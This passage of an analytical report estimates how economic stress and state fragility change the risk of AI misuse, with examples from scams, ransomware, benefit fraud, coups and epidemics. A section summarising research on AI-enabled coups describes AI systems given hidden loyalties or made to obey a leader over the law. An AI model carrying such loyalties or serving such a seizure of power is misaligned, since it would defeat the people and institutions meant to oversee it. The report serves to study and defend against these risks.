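Myanmar's scam industry is consistent with the lesson from Somalia, even though the country has been in civil war since a coup in 2021, because the scam compounds had local order and reliable infrastructure. Many of them are on land held by a single militia, the Karen National Army. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the militia in 2025, it said the group leased land to scam operators, sold them electricity and provided security. The compounds are also next to Thailand, a working state that supplied them with power, internet and people.

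That dependence gave other governments some leverage. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, internet and fuel to several border areas, and pressure from Thailand and China led the militias to release about 7,000 people. The remaining operators used generators and satellite internet until SpaceX disabled more than 2,500 of its Starlink terminals near suspected compounds that October. Each countermeasure worked for a time because compounds full of people are hard to relocate.

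In Cambodia, scam gangs get protection from a working state. Amnesty International identified 53 scam compounds there in 2025 and accused the government of deliberately ignoring the abuses. That October, US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a large Cambodian business group, with running forced-labour scam centres and paying bribes to protect them. They also sought to confiscate bitcoin then worth about $15 billion, enough for a gang to pay a police chief far more than the state does.

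The research on job loss and crime does not cover job-seekers who are tricked into this business. Recruiters advertise ordinary office jobs abroad, then take the applicants' passports. The UN human rights office found that many victims were well educated and spoke several languages. It also found that pandemic closures had left migrants stranded without work just as casino owners were moving into online fraud. A recession can therefore enlarge the scam workforce even if laid-off people are no more willing to break the law than before.

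In the risk calculation, captive workers mostly raise the number of attempts per actor, because the actor is the gang that owns the compound. If a gang doubles its staff from 500 to 1,000, it can approach about twice as many victims, but it still counts as one actor.

### Whether AI reduces the need for captive workers

Language models are good at the work of scammers who chat by text. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance scams and found that scam organisations already used language models widely. They estimated that 87% of the labour was structured conversation that AI could take over.

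They also ran a small week-long test in which participants chatted with either a person or an AI without knowing which. People trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operators. It is much easier to persuade someone to carry out a harmless request than to hand over their savings, so the gap may be smaller in a real scam.

If AI did take over 87% of the work, a compound with 1,000 workers could run the same number of scams with 130, or keep all 1,000 and run more than seven times as many until it ran out of victims or ways to launder the money. The difference matters a great deal to the captives, but there is not much evidence yet about which will happen. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime found that mentions of deepfakes on the criminal channels it watched rose by more than 600% in the first half of 2024, but mentions include advertisements and idle talk.

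Operators also use captives in ways that AI doesn't replace. They demand ransoms from families, open bank accounts in captives' names and put real people on video calls, sometimes with face-swapping software. So the number of captives may fall more slowly than the amount of typing they do.

A scam that needs only a dozen people no longer needs a compound, a militia or a nearby border, and could run from rented flats in almost any city. That would help people at risk of trafficking, but it would make raids and power cuts less effective, and state weakness would have less influence on where the crime takes place. Scenario D may therefore not keep its present share of online fraud.

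### Drones in the Sahel and Haiti

Small drones cost a few hundred dollars and suit places with little infrastructure because they need only a charged battery. In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM began dropping explosives from commercial drones in 2023. ACLED, an organisation that tracks conflicts, has since recorded dozens of JNIM drone strikes in Mali and Burkina Faso.

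Gangs control most of Haiti's capital and have used drones mainly to watch the police. From March 2025, a government task force working with a foreign security company flew explosive drones into areas that police could no longer enter. A strike that September killed at least eight children in the Cité Soleil district. A weak state may well adopt a new weapon before the armed groups it is fighting do, and have little control over how its forces use it.

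Reports from both places mostly describe drones with human pilots, so these attacks belong in the baseline and not in the estimate of AI misuse. AI could change this by steering a drone through the last part of its flight, which both sides in Ukraine have done to get around radio jamming. The pilot would then need less skill, and jamming would offer less protection.

### North Korea's income from hacking

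North Korea's government steals because it is short of money, whereas most misuse assessments assume that a hostile government has plenty. UN sanctions block most of the country's legal exports, and in 2024 a UN panel reported that cyberattacks brought in about half of its foreign currency. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in 2025, including about $1.5 billion in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. The total is nearly 7% of a year's output for an economy of perhaps $30 billion.

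North Korea also sends its programmers to work for foreign companies under false names. The UN panel estimated that they earn $250 million to $600 million a year. A US company that hires one usually mails a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper plugs it in so the programmer can control it from abroad. Christina Chapman, who kept such laptops at her home in Arizona, helped place workers at 309 US companies and bring in more than $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025.

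Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers depended on Claude to write code and answer colleagues in professional English. Without it, they apparently could not have passed the interviews or kept the jobs. The scheme used to need years of training for each worker, and AI removes that limit by replacing the skill.

Job losses in rich countries could raise or lower this income. More people would need money badly enough to keep a stranger's laptops in a spare room. But if companies replace junior remote programmers with AI, North Koreans will have fewer jobs to take, and their government might assign more of its programmers to theft.

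Measures of state fragility don't help identify this kind of attacker. North Korea is poor and isolated, but its government firmly controls its territory and can train hackers from a young age. An assessor could check whether another state has lost most of its legal foreign income, has skilled hackers, and has little left to lose from further sanctions. Few countries besides North Korea meet all three conditions.

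### Officials and soldiers who change sides

A government can also become a source of risk when its officials work for someone else. In the Philippines, police raided a scam centre in Bamban in 2024 and found that it stood on land linked to the mayor, Alice Guo. In 2025, a court sentenced Guo to life in prison for human trafficking. Menkhaus gives an earlier example from Kenya, where suspects in a 2002 terrorist attack escaped from police who were widely thought to have taken a bribe.

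Unpaid wages increase the risk. Many Afghan police and soldiers had gone months without full pay when the Taliban advanced in 2021, and some units surrendered their posts and equipment without a fight. In the AI era, an unpaid official might sell access to a tax database, a police surveillance system or a telephone network without leaving the office. An assessor should check whether the people who run these systems are paid on time, since late pay is often visible months before anyone changes sides.

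### Economic shocks and coups

In a coup, the attackers come from within the state. *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that coups were about 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. *When to Expect a Coup d'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 proposed causes in many combinations. Slow economic growth was among the few consistently linked to coups, along with earlier coups and other political violence.

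Slow growth might be a result of coup risk, since investors leave when they expect trouble. *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Kim, 2016) avoids this problem by using drops in growth caused by unusual rainfall and temperatures, which coup risk doesn't affect. Coup attempts became more likely after these drops too. This is good evidence for a causal effect, but it comes mostly from poorer countries where the weather affects a large part of the economy.

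For a rich democracy in scenario B or C, the usual risk of a coup is so close to zero that it would still be tiny if it tripled. The effect matters more in scenario D. A new military government could also take over whatever surveillance and hacking systems its predecessor had bought.

### Whether AI could replace the people a coup needs

Coups often fail because too few people cooperate. In March 1920 the German government ordered a naval brigade to disband, which would have put its men out of work. The brigade marched on Berlin and installed a new chancellor, Wolfgang Kapp. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

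*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need to persuade thousands of people. The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might deploy AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and government later adopt. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than everyone else.

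Economic stress could add to the danger in two ways that follow from the Kapp case. Workers have little leverage in a strike if AI already does their work. A government that cannot pay its staff also has a strong reason to replace them with AI, which would remove clerks and officers who might refuse an illegal order. These cuts would look like ordinary budget savings.

The main objection is that a coup needs physical force. Software can't hold a parliament building, and armies still depend on people to drive, guard and repair things. Rival politicians, courts and companies would also have AI. Davidson and colleagues focus mostly on systems far more capable than those of early 2025, used by a military that has automated much of its work. Their argument depends on how far that automation goes and whether anyone outside the leadership can inspect the systems.

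There is no past case of an AI-enabled coup to use as a baseline, so assessors need to treat it as a separate scenario. They can track the conditions such a coup depends on: how many government jobs AI has taken over from people who could have refused an order, who can change the AI systems' instructions, and whether a second authority has to approve the change.

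## Estimating how much more damage a successful attack does

KNP Logistics, a British haulage group with about 500 lorries, collapsed three months after a ransomware attack in 2023, and about 730 people lost their jobs. Business was already difficult, and the attack damaged the financial records that KNP needed to attract new investment. A richer company might have survived the same attack. Economic stress can make misuse more harmful even if attackers do not become more numerous or skilled, because victims have less money in reserve and institutions take longer to recover.

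### Keeping damage separate from the chance of success

The chance of success covers everything up to the point where the attackers get what they want, such as locking a firm's files, and damage covers everything afterwards. If a firm lays off its only IT employee, an intruder is more likely to finish the attack because nobody responds to alerts, and the outage lasts longer because nobody is there to restore the computers. An assessor can count both effects, but shouldn't raise the damage estimate just because the firm's defences are weaker, since the chance of success already accounts for that.

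Total losses are also a risky guide to the damage each successful attack does. The 26% rise in reported US online crime losses in 2025 could reflect more attacks, a higher success rate or larger losses per successful attack.

In SaferAI's ransomware example, a successful attack costs $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an expected ransom of $165,000 (30% of victims pay an average of $550,000). If only 25% of victims paid in a recession, and the average payment dropped to $440,000, the expected ransom would fall to $110,000 and the damage multiplier would be 0.93. If recovery also cost 25% more because outages lasted longer, the multiplier would be 1.13. If one victim in twenty then closed, at an extra cost of $2 million to its owners, workers and suppliers, the multiplier would be about 1.25.

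### Benefit fraud during the pandemic

When millions of Americans lost their jobs in 2020, Congress created several temporary unemployment benefits. Criminals used stolen identities to claim them, and the Department of Labor says domestic and international criminal organisations targeted the benefits heavily. The programme for self-employed people at first accepted applicants' own word that they had lost work.

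GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report from Congress's auditor, estimates that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11–15% of unemployment benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023. The Labor Department considers this too high. Its inspector general (Department of Labor OIG, 2026) puts the amount stolen at more than $76 billion. Even $76 billion is over three times what Americans reported losing to all online crime in 2025.

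Only the larger payments belong in the damage term, because they raised the damage per successful claim. For several months Congress added $600 a week to a typical payment of about $380, so a successful false claim paid about 2.6 times as much per week. The flood of false claims raised the number of attempts, and the weak checks raised the chance of success.

Very little of the money came back. GAO found that states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments by May 2023. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a congressman put the share recovered at 5% during a hearing in March.

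Most of this fraud happened before ChatGPT existed, so it is evidence of the baseline without generative AI. AI could now help criminals forge documents and file claims in bulk, but that would mainly affect how many attempts they make and how often they succeed. An assessor who assumes that benefits reduce the number of malicious actors should also count benefit programs as a target for fraud.

### The ransomware attacks on Costa Rica

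In April 2022 Conti, a Russia-linked ransomware gang, locked files at Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million, then $20 million. The government refused to pay. It lost its online tax and customs systems, and the new president declared a national emergency. At the end of May a second attack hit the agency that runs the public hospitals. Q Costa Rica's *Conti's Attack Against Costa Rica Sparks a New Ransomware Era* reports that the agency had rescheduled 34,677 appointments by 6 June, about 7% of the total. The agency's systems were off for about two months, according to the Council of Europe.

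The most quoted estimate of the damage to Costa Rica is probably much too high. *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, puts it at about $1.6 billion, or 2.3% of GDP, apparently by multiplying a loss of $30 million a day by 56 days. Counted from the day the ministry's systems locked, those days all fall in the second quarter, so the loss would be about 9% of that quarter's output. But the IMF's *Costa Rica Third Review Under the Extended Arrangement* (2022) shows that the economy was 6.5% larger in that quarter than a year earlier. For the World Bank figure to be right, growth without the attack would have had to be about 16%, nearly double the previous quarter's 8.4%.

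Much of the trade was probably delayed rather than lost, since importers can usually still sell goods that sit in port for three weeks. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 8.4% and the attack caused the whole slowdown, the cost was roughly $300 million. The IMF attributes most of the slowdown to global conditions, so the true cost may be even lower.

Costa Rica also had financial reserves and foreign help. The attack disabled the systems that handled income taxes and customs duties, which supply about half of government revenue, but taxpayers could pay through their banks. Moody's *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks* (2022) notes that the government had more cash than in late 2018, when it needed an emergency loan from the central bank. The government could also draw on $284 million in IMF financing, and the US, Spain and Israel sent technical help. Conti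 urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government, but no unrest followed.

A government in scenario C, with falling revenue and shrinking services, would be less able to cope with an attack. About $900 million in taxes would normally pass through the disabled systems in two months. If all of it arrived three months late and the government borrowed the full amount at 12% a year, the interest would be about $27 million. Costa Rica spent about $25 million on recovering its data, according to Q Costa Rica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data*, so adding the interest would roughly double the direct cost to the government. A government that could not borrow might stop paying its staff, including the police.

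### Deaths when hospitals lose their computers

*Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, uses insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people over 65, to examine 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and patient numbers recovered within two to three weeks.

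For patients already in hospital when the attack began, the chance of dying there rose by 0.77 percentage points compared with patients at other hospitals in the same state, and by 1.2 points compared with patients at hospitals attacked later. These estimates amount to roughly one extra death for every 80 to 130 patients, or a relative increase of 21–36%. The lower estimate is only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The increase is 34–38% in the version published in 2026, according to *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase*, a summary by the email security company Paubox.

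McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients may therefore have been so ill that the attack brought their deaths forward by only days or weeks.

Paubox also cites an estimate from an earlier version that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients, a little under one per attack. US agencies value preventing a death at about $13 million when assessing new regulations. At that value, the deaths add about $7 million to $12 million to the harm from an average hospital attack, many times the $815,000 in SaferAI's small-firm example. The $13 million is an average for the whole population, so it may overstate the loss for very old or ill patients, but an estimate that left out deaths would still miss most of the harm.

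Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at those hospitals. That depends on having a hospital nearby with room. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, the median journey to the nearest unaffected hospital was over 30 minutes for patients of rural hospitals under attack, compared with under 10 for patients of urban ones. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) suggests that a similar disruption may therefore do more harm in rural areas, but it measured patient numbers and revenue, not deaths.

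Budget cuts that closed neighbouring hospitals would put more places in the same position as rural areas. The study's data allow a rough estimate of the effect. In 31 of the 74 attacks (42%), news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, and the increase in deaths at those hospitals was about 1.6 times the average. If stress made every attack that severe, the multiplier would be 1.6. If it raised the share of such attacks from 42% to 60%, the multiplier would be about 1.2.

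### What the Ebola epidemic shows about slow responses

Damage can grow much faster when an attack uses a disease that spreads from person to person. The West African Ebola epidemic was natural, so it is useful here only as evidence about response capacity. The virus began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, but health officials did not identify it until March 2014, and the World Health Organization waited until August to declare an international emergency. More than 28,600 people caught the disease and over 11,300 died, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

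In September 2014 the number of Ebola cases in Liberia was doubling about every 24 days. At that rate, a response that arrives a week late faces 1.2 times as many cases, a month late 2.4 times as many, and two months late nearly six times as many.

The epidemic also weakened the response to it. Liberia lost about 8% of its doctors, nurses and midwives to Ebola, and many people stopped getting treatment for other diseases. Parpia and colleagues estimated in 2016 that halving access to care would have caused about 10,600 extra deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis across the three countries, almost as many as Ebola caused directly.

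A national fragility score would have been a poor guide to which countries could contain Ebola in 2014. That year's Fragile States Index rated Nigeria as more fragile than Liberia or Sierra Leone. But when an infected traveller flew to Lagos in July, Nigeria used an emergency centre and trained staff from its polio campaign to trace nearly 900 contacts, and it stopped the outbreak at 20 cases and eight deaths. Nigeria was also lucky that the traveller went almost straight from the airport to a hospital. For a biological attack, an assessor should check for laboratories, contact tracers and spare hospital beds.

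### Scams aimed at people who need money

Someone who has just lost a job may be easier to deceive. In one common scam, the victim gets simple online work, such as rating products, and watches their supposed earnings grow. To withdraw the money, they must pay a deposit, which the scammer keeps.

The FBI recorded losses of $362.9 million from employment scams in 2025 and $8.6 billion from investment scams. It does not break these figures down by the victim's income or job status, so they cannot show how much more people lose when they are unemployed. Reports of the product-rating scam to the US Federal Trade Commission rose from none in 2020 to about 20,000 in the first half of 2024. Unemployment was only about 4% by then, so mass layoffs can't explain the growth.

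Employment scams account for less than 2% of all reported online losses, so even if they doubled, the total would barely change. Investment scams affect the total much more. A person in debt may be tempted by a promise of quick returns but have little to invest. If more people fall for a scam, its chance of success rises, but the damage from each successful attack rises only if victims lose more.

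In 2025, the first year the FBI counted AI-related complaints, it received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, and listed employment and investment scams among the uses of AI (PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*). The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all online crime complaints. This doesn't prove that AI doubles the damage, because about 70% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, according to figures in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and those scams are expensive with or without AI. The count is also probably too low, since many victims cannot tell that a scammer used AI.

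### False rumours during a bank run or riot

In June 2014, a week after a run had brought down another large Bulgarian bank, emails and text messages falsely claimed that First Investment Bank was in trouble too. Customers withdrew about 800 million leva, more than $500 million, within hours. The European Commission approved a credit line to support the country's banks, and the panic ended. The rumour probably worked because people had just watched a similar bank fail.

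Evidence that AI makes such rumours more damaging is weak. In a 2025 British test, researchers used AI to write false stories about a bank's safety and showed samples to 500 bank customers. About 60% said they would be at least somewhat likely to move their money. But people often don't do what they say they would in surveys, as the Soviet weapons scientists showed, and deposit insurance gives most customers little reason to rush.

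False claims can also make unrest worse. After a man killed three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, people spread a false name for him and claimed he was an asylum seeker, and riots followed in many towns. Ordinary social media posts were enough to spread the story. Nobody has measured how much smaller the riots would have been without it, or how much AI would have added. There is no sound basis for a multiplier, so false information during a panic needs its own scenario.

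### Why poverty can limit the damage

Attackers can steal less from poorer victims. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to online crime in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties, according to AARP. Older people have had longer to save, and many live on pensions, which don't depend on having a job. If a tenth of potential victims lost their jobs and attackers could then steal half as much from them, the average loss would fall by about 5%.

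A small loss can cause a poor victim more hardship than a larger loss causes a wealthy one. Someone with $600 left who loses $500 might miss the rent, while a wealthy person might hardly notice losing $5,000. An assessor should report the dollar loss separately from the number of people left unable to meet basic needs.

Less digitised countries also have fewer systems exposed to attack. A clinic with paper records can keep treating patients during a cyberattack. Vergara Cobos and colleagues found that attackers seeking money mostly choose rich countries, while attacks elsewhere are more often political or disruptive and mainly hit public administration. This protection may be shrinking, though. The World Bank's *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (2024) reports that cyber incidents are rising by 37% a year in upper-middle-income countries, compared with 21% worldwide. Part of that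 increase may reflect better news coverage, since the data come from media reports.

### Damage multipliers by type of attack

For scenarios A to C, these multipliers are relative to damage in a normal year in the same country. For scenario D, the already fragile state, they are relative to damage in a capable state, because most damage estimates come from rich countries. An assessor who has local damage data for D should use a multiplier of 1.

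| Type of attack | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against small firms, in dollars | 0.9 to 1.2; best guess 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.3; best guess 1.1 | Probably below 1 |
| Ransomware against hospitals, in deaths | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.6; best guess 1.2 | No reliable estimate |
| Attacks on tax and payment systems, in direct public cost | 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.0; best guess 1.3 | No reliable estimate |
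| Benefit fraud, in dollars per false claim | Up to 2.6 with emergency top-ups; otherwise 1.0 | 1.0 or below, as benefits shrink | Near zero where no benefits exist |
| Scams against individuals, in dollars | 0.9 to 1.0; best guess 0.95 | 0.9 to 1.0; best guess 0.95 | Below 1 |
| Deliberate release of a contagious disease, in cases | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.5; best guess 1.2 | 1.2 to 6; best guess 2.4 |

The best guesses for disease are based on the assumption that the response arrives a week late in C and a month late in D, with cases doubling every 24 days as they did in Liberia. The same delay would do much more damage if the disease spread faster. If cases doubled every week, a month's delay would multiply them by about 20.

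## A worked reassessment with numbers

This example uses an imaginary type of online extortion in a country where jobs, policing and public budgets are normal. A thousand people or groups attempt it, each about ten times a year. One attempt in fifty succeeds, and each success does $500,000 of damage. That makes 10,000 attempts, 200 successes and $100 million of expected harm a year.

Now put the country in scenario C, where a tenth of workers lose their jobs, tax revenue falls and the government cuts services.

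| Term | Stable year | Multiplier | Scenario C | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 1.043 | 1,043 | 6% |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 1.2 | 12 | 26% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1.25 | 2.5% | 31% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | 1.3 | $650,000 | 37% |
| Expected harm | $100 million | 2.03 | $203 million | 100% |

Expected harm doubles, although only 43 of the 1,043 attackers are new. Most of the rise comes from attackers trying more often and succeeding more often, and from victims recovering more slowly.

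The shares in the last column are calculated with logarithms because they would otherwise depend on the order in which the changes are applied. The 43 new attackers add $4.3 million if they arrive before anything else changes, but $8.4 million if they arrive last, when each attacker already does more harm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so each multiplier gets the same share in any order. Murray and colleagues used this method to divide AI's effect among the four terms.

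### How much of the doubling rests on evidence

Only the smallest multiplier comes directly from data. It is the 43% rise in economic crime that Britto and colleagues found, applied to a tenth of workers. Even this multiplier is valid only if online extortion responds to job loss as offline crime does.

The other three are assumptions, and they are harsher than the evidence suggests. Sudden police layoffs and an end to operations against criminal services would raise attempts by about 6%, rather than the assumed 20%. For success, the best guess was no change from the new recruits' skills and a 5% rise from losing a ransomware warning unit. For damage to small firms, the best guess was 1.1, with 1.3 at the top of the range.

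With those best guesses, and 1.05 for actors, expected harm rises to about $129 million. The new offenders then account for 19% of the rise, so the 6% in the table is small partly because the other assumptions are so severe. The $203 million is best read as a stress test for several things going badly at once.

### Adding a model that triples the risk

Suppose a developer releases a model that triples expected harm in either kind of year. In the stable year, harm rises from $100 million to $300 million, so the model's marginal risk is $200 million. In the stressed year, it rises from $203 million to $610 million, so the marginal risk is $407 million. The model's capabilities and test scores are the same in both years.

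The general formula is:

marginal risk = stable baseline × stress multiplier × (uplift ratio − 1)

A developer willing to accept $250 million of added harm would release this model in the stable year but not in the stressed one. To keep the added harm at $200 million in the stressed year, the model's safeguards would have to prevent about half of the harm it would otherwise add.

The same arithmetic applies to a published estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much cyber harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through the company's servers. It starts from $500 billion a year of cybercrime damage worldwide and arrives at about $68 billion of added harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release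 allows.

These dollar results are proportional to the baseline. If safeguards cut access to 1%, the model would add about $0.7 billion in a normal year, which is under the limit, but $1.4 billion if stress doubled the baseline, which is over it. A crisis in one country would raise the worldwide baseline by far less than that, and Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. But the example shows how safeguards can pass one year and fail the next without becoming less effective.

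### If the model changes what stress does

So far, the model has tripled risk whatever the economy was doing. That may be wrong in either direction.

Suppose success rises by 25% under stress only because skilled programmers lose their jobs and join gangs. If the model gives every attacker those programmers' skills, their arrival no longer improves anyone's chances. Harm with the model then rises to $488 million instead of $610 million, and the uplift ratio under stress drops from 3 to 2.4.

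Stress could also make the model more useful to attackers. A laid-off programmer may gain more from it than the average gang does, or an understaffed agency may fail to follow up on misuse that companies report. If the ratio rose to 4, the marginal risk would be three times its level in the stable year.

| Assumption | Uplift ratio under stress | Harm without the model | Harm with it | Marginal risk |
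|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress does not affect uplift | 3.0 | $203 million | $610 million | $407 million |
| The model replaces skilled recruits | 2.4 | $203 million | $488 million | $285 million |
| Stress and uplift reinforce each other | 4.0 | $203 million | $814 million | $610 million |

The marginal risk is higher than in the stable year in all three cases. Stress would leave it unchanged only if the uplift ratio fell from 3 to about 2, which would halve the effect the model adds. That seems unlikely for extortion, because finding victims and collecting money take time whatever the attacker's skill.

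Recent evidence from criminal forums fits reinforcement somewhat better than replacement. Hughes and colleagues report that forum users began adopting Claude for coding in large numbers in January 2026. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results without expertise, while others reported falling prices and a shortage of freelance software work. A skilled person might turn to crime under those conditions, with a tool that suits them. But many users who finished an AI-assisted project couldn't make money from it, so the increase from 3 to 4 is only an assumption.

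### Replacing single numbers with ranges

A single figure such as $129 million doesn't show how uncertain its inputs are. This table gives a range for each multiplier in scenario C. The last two columns show expected harm without the model when that multiplier is at its lowest or highest value and the others stay at their best guesses.

| Multiplier | Low | Best guess | High | Harm at the low value | Harm at the high value |
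|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.30 | $122 million | $159 million |
| Attempts per actor | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.20 | $121 million | $146 million |
| Chance of success | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.30 | $110 million | $159 million |
| Damage per success | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 | $105 million | $152 million |

The ranges come from the earlier estimates, with a somewhat higher upper limit for attempts. Multiplying the low values gives $81 million, and multiplying the high values gives $264 million. Both results are possible, but each requires four extreme values at once. A Monte Carlo simulation, like SaferAI's, estimates how likely the results in between are. With 10,000 random draws sorted by size, the middle 90% lie between the 500th and the 9,500th.

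The analyst chooses how heavily to weight the draws towards the best guess. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a curve called PERT, whose average is (low + 4 × best guess + high) ÷ 6. For actors, this average is 1.083, above the best guess of 1.05 because the range extends much further up than down.

If the four draws are independent, the average result is about $136 million, and the middle 90% of results fall between roughly $110 million and $165 million. The stress test's $203 million is well above that range. But the multipliers probably tend to rise together, which would make such a high result less surprising.

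### Inputs that move together

One event can change the terms for attempts, success and damage together. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that job displacement raises the need for benefits while reducing tax revenue. A government might therefore cut police, warning units and hospital budgets in the same year.

Suppose there is an even chance that the government makes deep cuts. If it does, attempts rise by 20%, their success rate by 25% and the damage from each successful attempt by 30%, which together nearly double the harm. If it doesn't, nothing changes. On average, harm rises by about 48%.

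An assessor who treated the three terms as independent, each with an even chance of rising, would expect all three to rise together only one time in eight. The assessor's average increase, 42%, would be close, but they would greatly underestimate the chance of the worst outcome.

Risk analysts disagree about how much effort to put into modeling links between inputs. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) found that the choice of input ranges probably affects the result more than including correlations does, and that correlations have little effect on the main part of the distribution unless they and the variances are large. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, call it a myth that analysts can safely ignore small correlations. They are mainly concerned with the extremes of the distribution, where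 links between inputs can change the result radically. They also object to assuming independence just because nobody has data on the links.

If all four multipliers rise and fall together as closely as possible, the average increases only from $136 million to about $139 million, but the middle 90% of results widens to roughly $95 million to $195 million. An assessor could therefore ignore the correlations when estimating a typical year, but not when planning for a bad one.

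Some links narrow the range instead. If many newcomers are beginners, a higher number of actors goes with a lower chance of success.

The clearest way to include a link between the inputs is to simulate their shared cause. Here, that means drawing the size of the budget cut first and letting it set the ranges for attempts, success and damage. A police chief or a budget official can check this assumption without knowing any statistics. Where no one can identify the cause, a formula called a copula can make the draws move together without changing each input's own range. Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, showed that the choice of method can change the results substantially.

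### Finding out which inputs matter

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to show how far the answer moves. Moving each input in the table of ranges from its low to its high value changes the answer most for success ($49 million) and damage ($47 million). The number of actors changes it by $37 million, even though its best guess adds only 5%, because the evidence points to a small effect but doesn't rule out a larger one.

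None of these matters as much as the uplift ratio. With the other inputs held at their best guesses, varying the ratio from 1.5 to 5 moves the marginal risk from $64 million to $514 million. Real disagreements can be at least this wide. For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues found that human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. An assessor with time to improve only one estimate should usually work on the uplift.

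A sensitivity test can also show that a conclusion holds even when the numbers behind it are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues attribute nearly three-quarters of their $68 billion to phishing, fake invoices and common malware, the attacks that defensive AI handles best. Their main estimate leaves out defensive AI. When they assumed that it would prevent 75% of the added harm from these attacks, the total fell to about $31 billion, still far above $1 billion. Their conclusion about public release therefore held, but their conclusion about releasing the model only to vetted customers was less secure because it depended on the baseline.

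### Five kinds of misuse in four scenarios

The worked example covers one crime in one scenario. The next table extends the reassessment to other kinds of misuse, using the earlier estimates where available and judgement where they are not. The figures are multipliers on harm without AI. In A to C, they compare a stressed year with a normal one in the same country. In D, they compare a fragile state with a capable one. The exception in D is the figure for political violence, which compares a year with a new income shock to a normal year in the same fragile state.

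| Misuse | A. Recession, capable state | B. Lasting displacement | C. Displacement and cuts | D. Already fragile state | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against individuals | Little change: 0.9 to 1.1 | Little change: 0.9 to 1.2 | Up slightly: 1.05 (0.9 to 1.4) | Up for gangs that gain protection: 1.0 to 1.2 in one year | Medium in A and B, low in C and D |
| Ransomware against small firms | Little change: 0.9 to 1.2 | Up slightly: 1.1 (0.9 to 1.5) | Up: 1.3 (0.9 to 2.0) | Up for gangs that gain protection: 1.0 to 1.2 in one year | Low to medium |
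| Biological attack, cases per attack | No change | No change | Up: 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | Up: 2.4 (1.2 to 6) | Medium on direction, very low on size |
| Political violence | Little change: 1.0 to 1.1 | Little change, but count attacks on AI companies separately | Unrest of all kinds up: 1.3 to 2; serious attacks probably less | Up: 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | Medium on unrest, low on attacks |
| State misuse | No change | No change | Perhaps up; no reliable number | Up; no reliable number | Medium on direction in D, none on size |

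An important exception in scenario A is that benefit fraud can rise enormously if the government introduces generous emergency benefits with weak checks, as happened in the US during the pandemic.

The largest multipliers do not necessarily add the most harm. Americans reported losing $20.87 billion to online crime in 2025, so a 5% rise would add about $1 billion, while doubling a very rare crime might add almost nothing. AI is also likely to affect fraud and hacking before it affects violence. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that digital crimes are the most exposed to autonomous AI because they need no physical body. Violent crime would change later, and only if suitable machines spread beyond armies and laboratories. Even a small stress multiplier on fraud could therefore soon combine with a large uplift from AI.

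### Attacks too rare for an average

Multiplying averages gives reasonable estimates for a crime that happens 200 times a year, but not for an attack that might happen once in a century.

Suppose five people in a country want to attempt an attack that would do $100 billion of damage and have the skill to do so, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in any year. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but it would come as a $100 billion loss about once every 200 years on average, with no damage in the other years.

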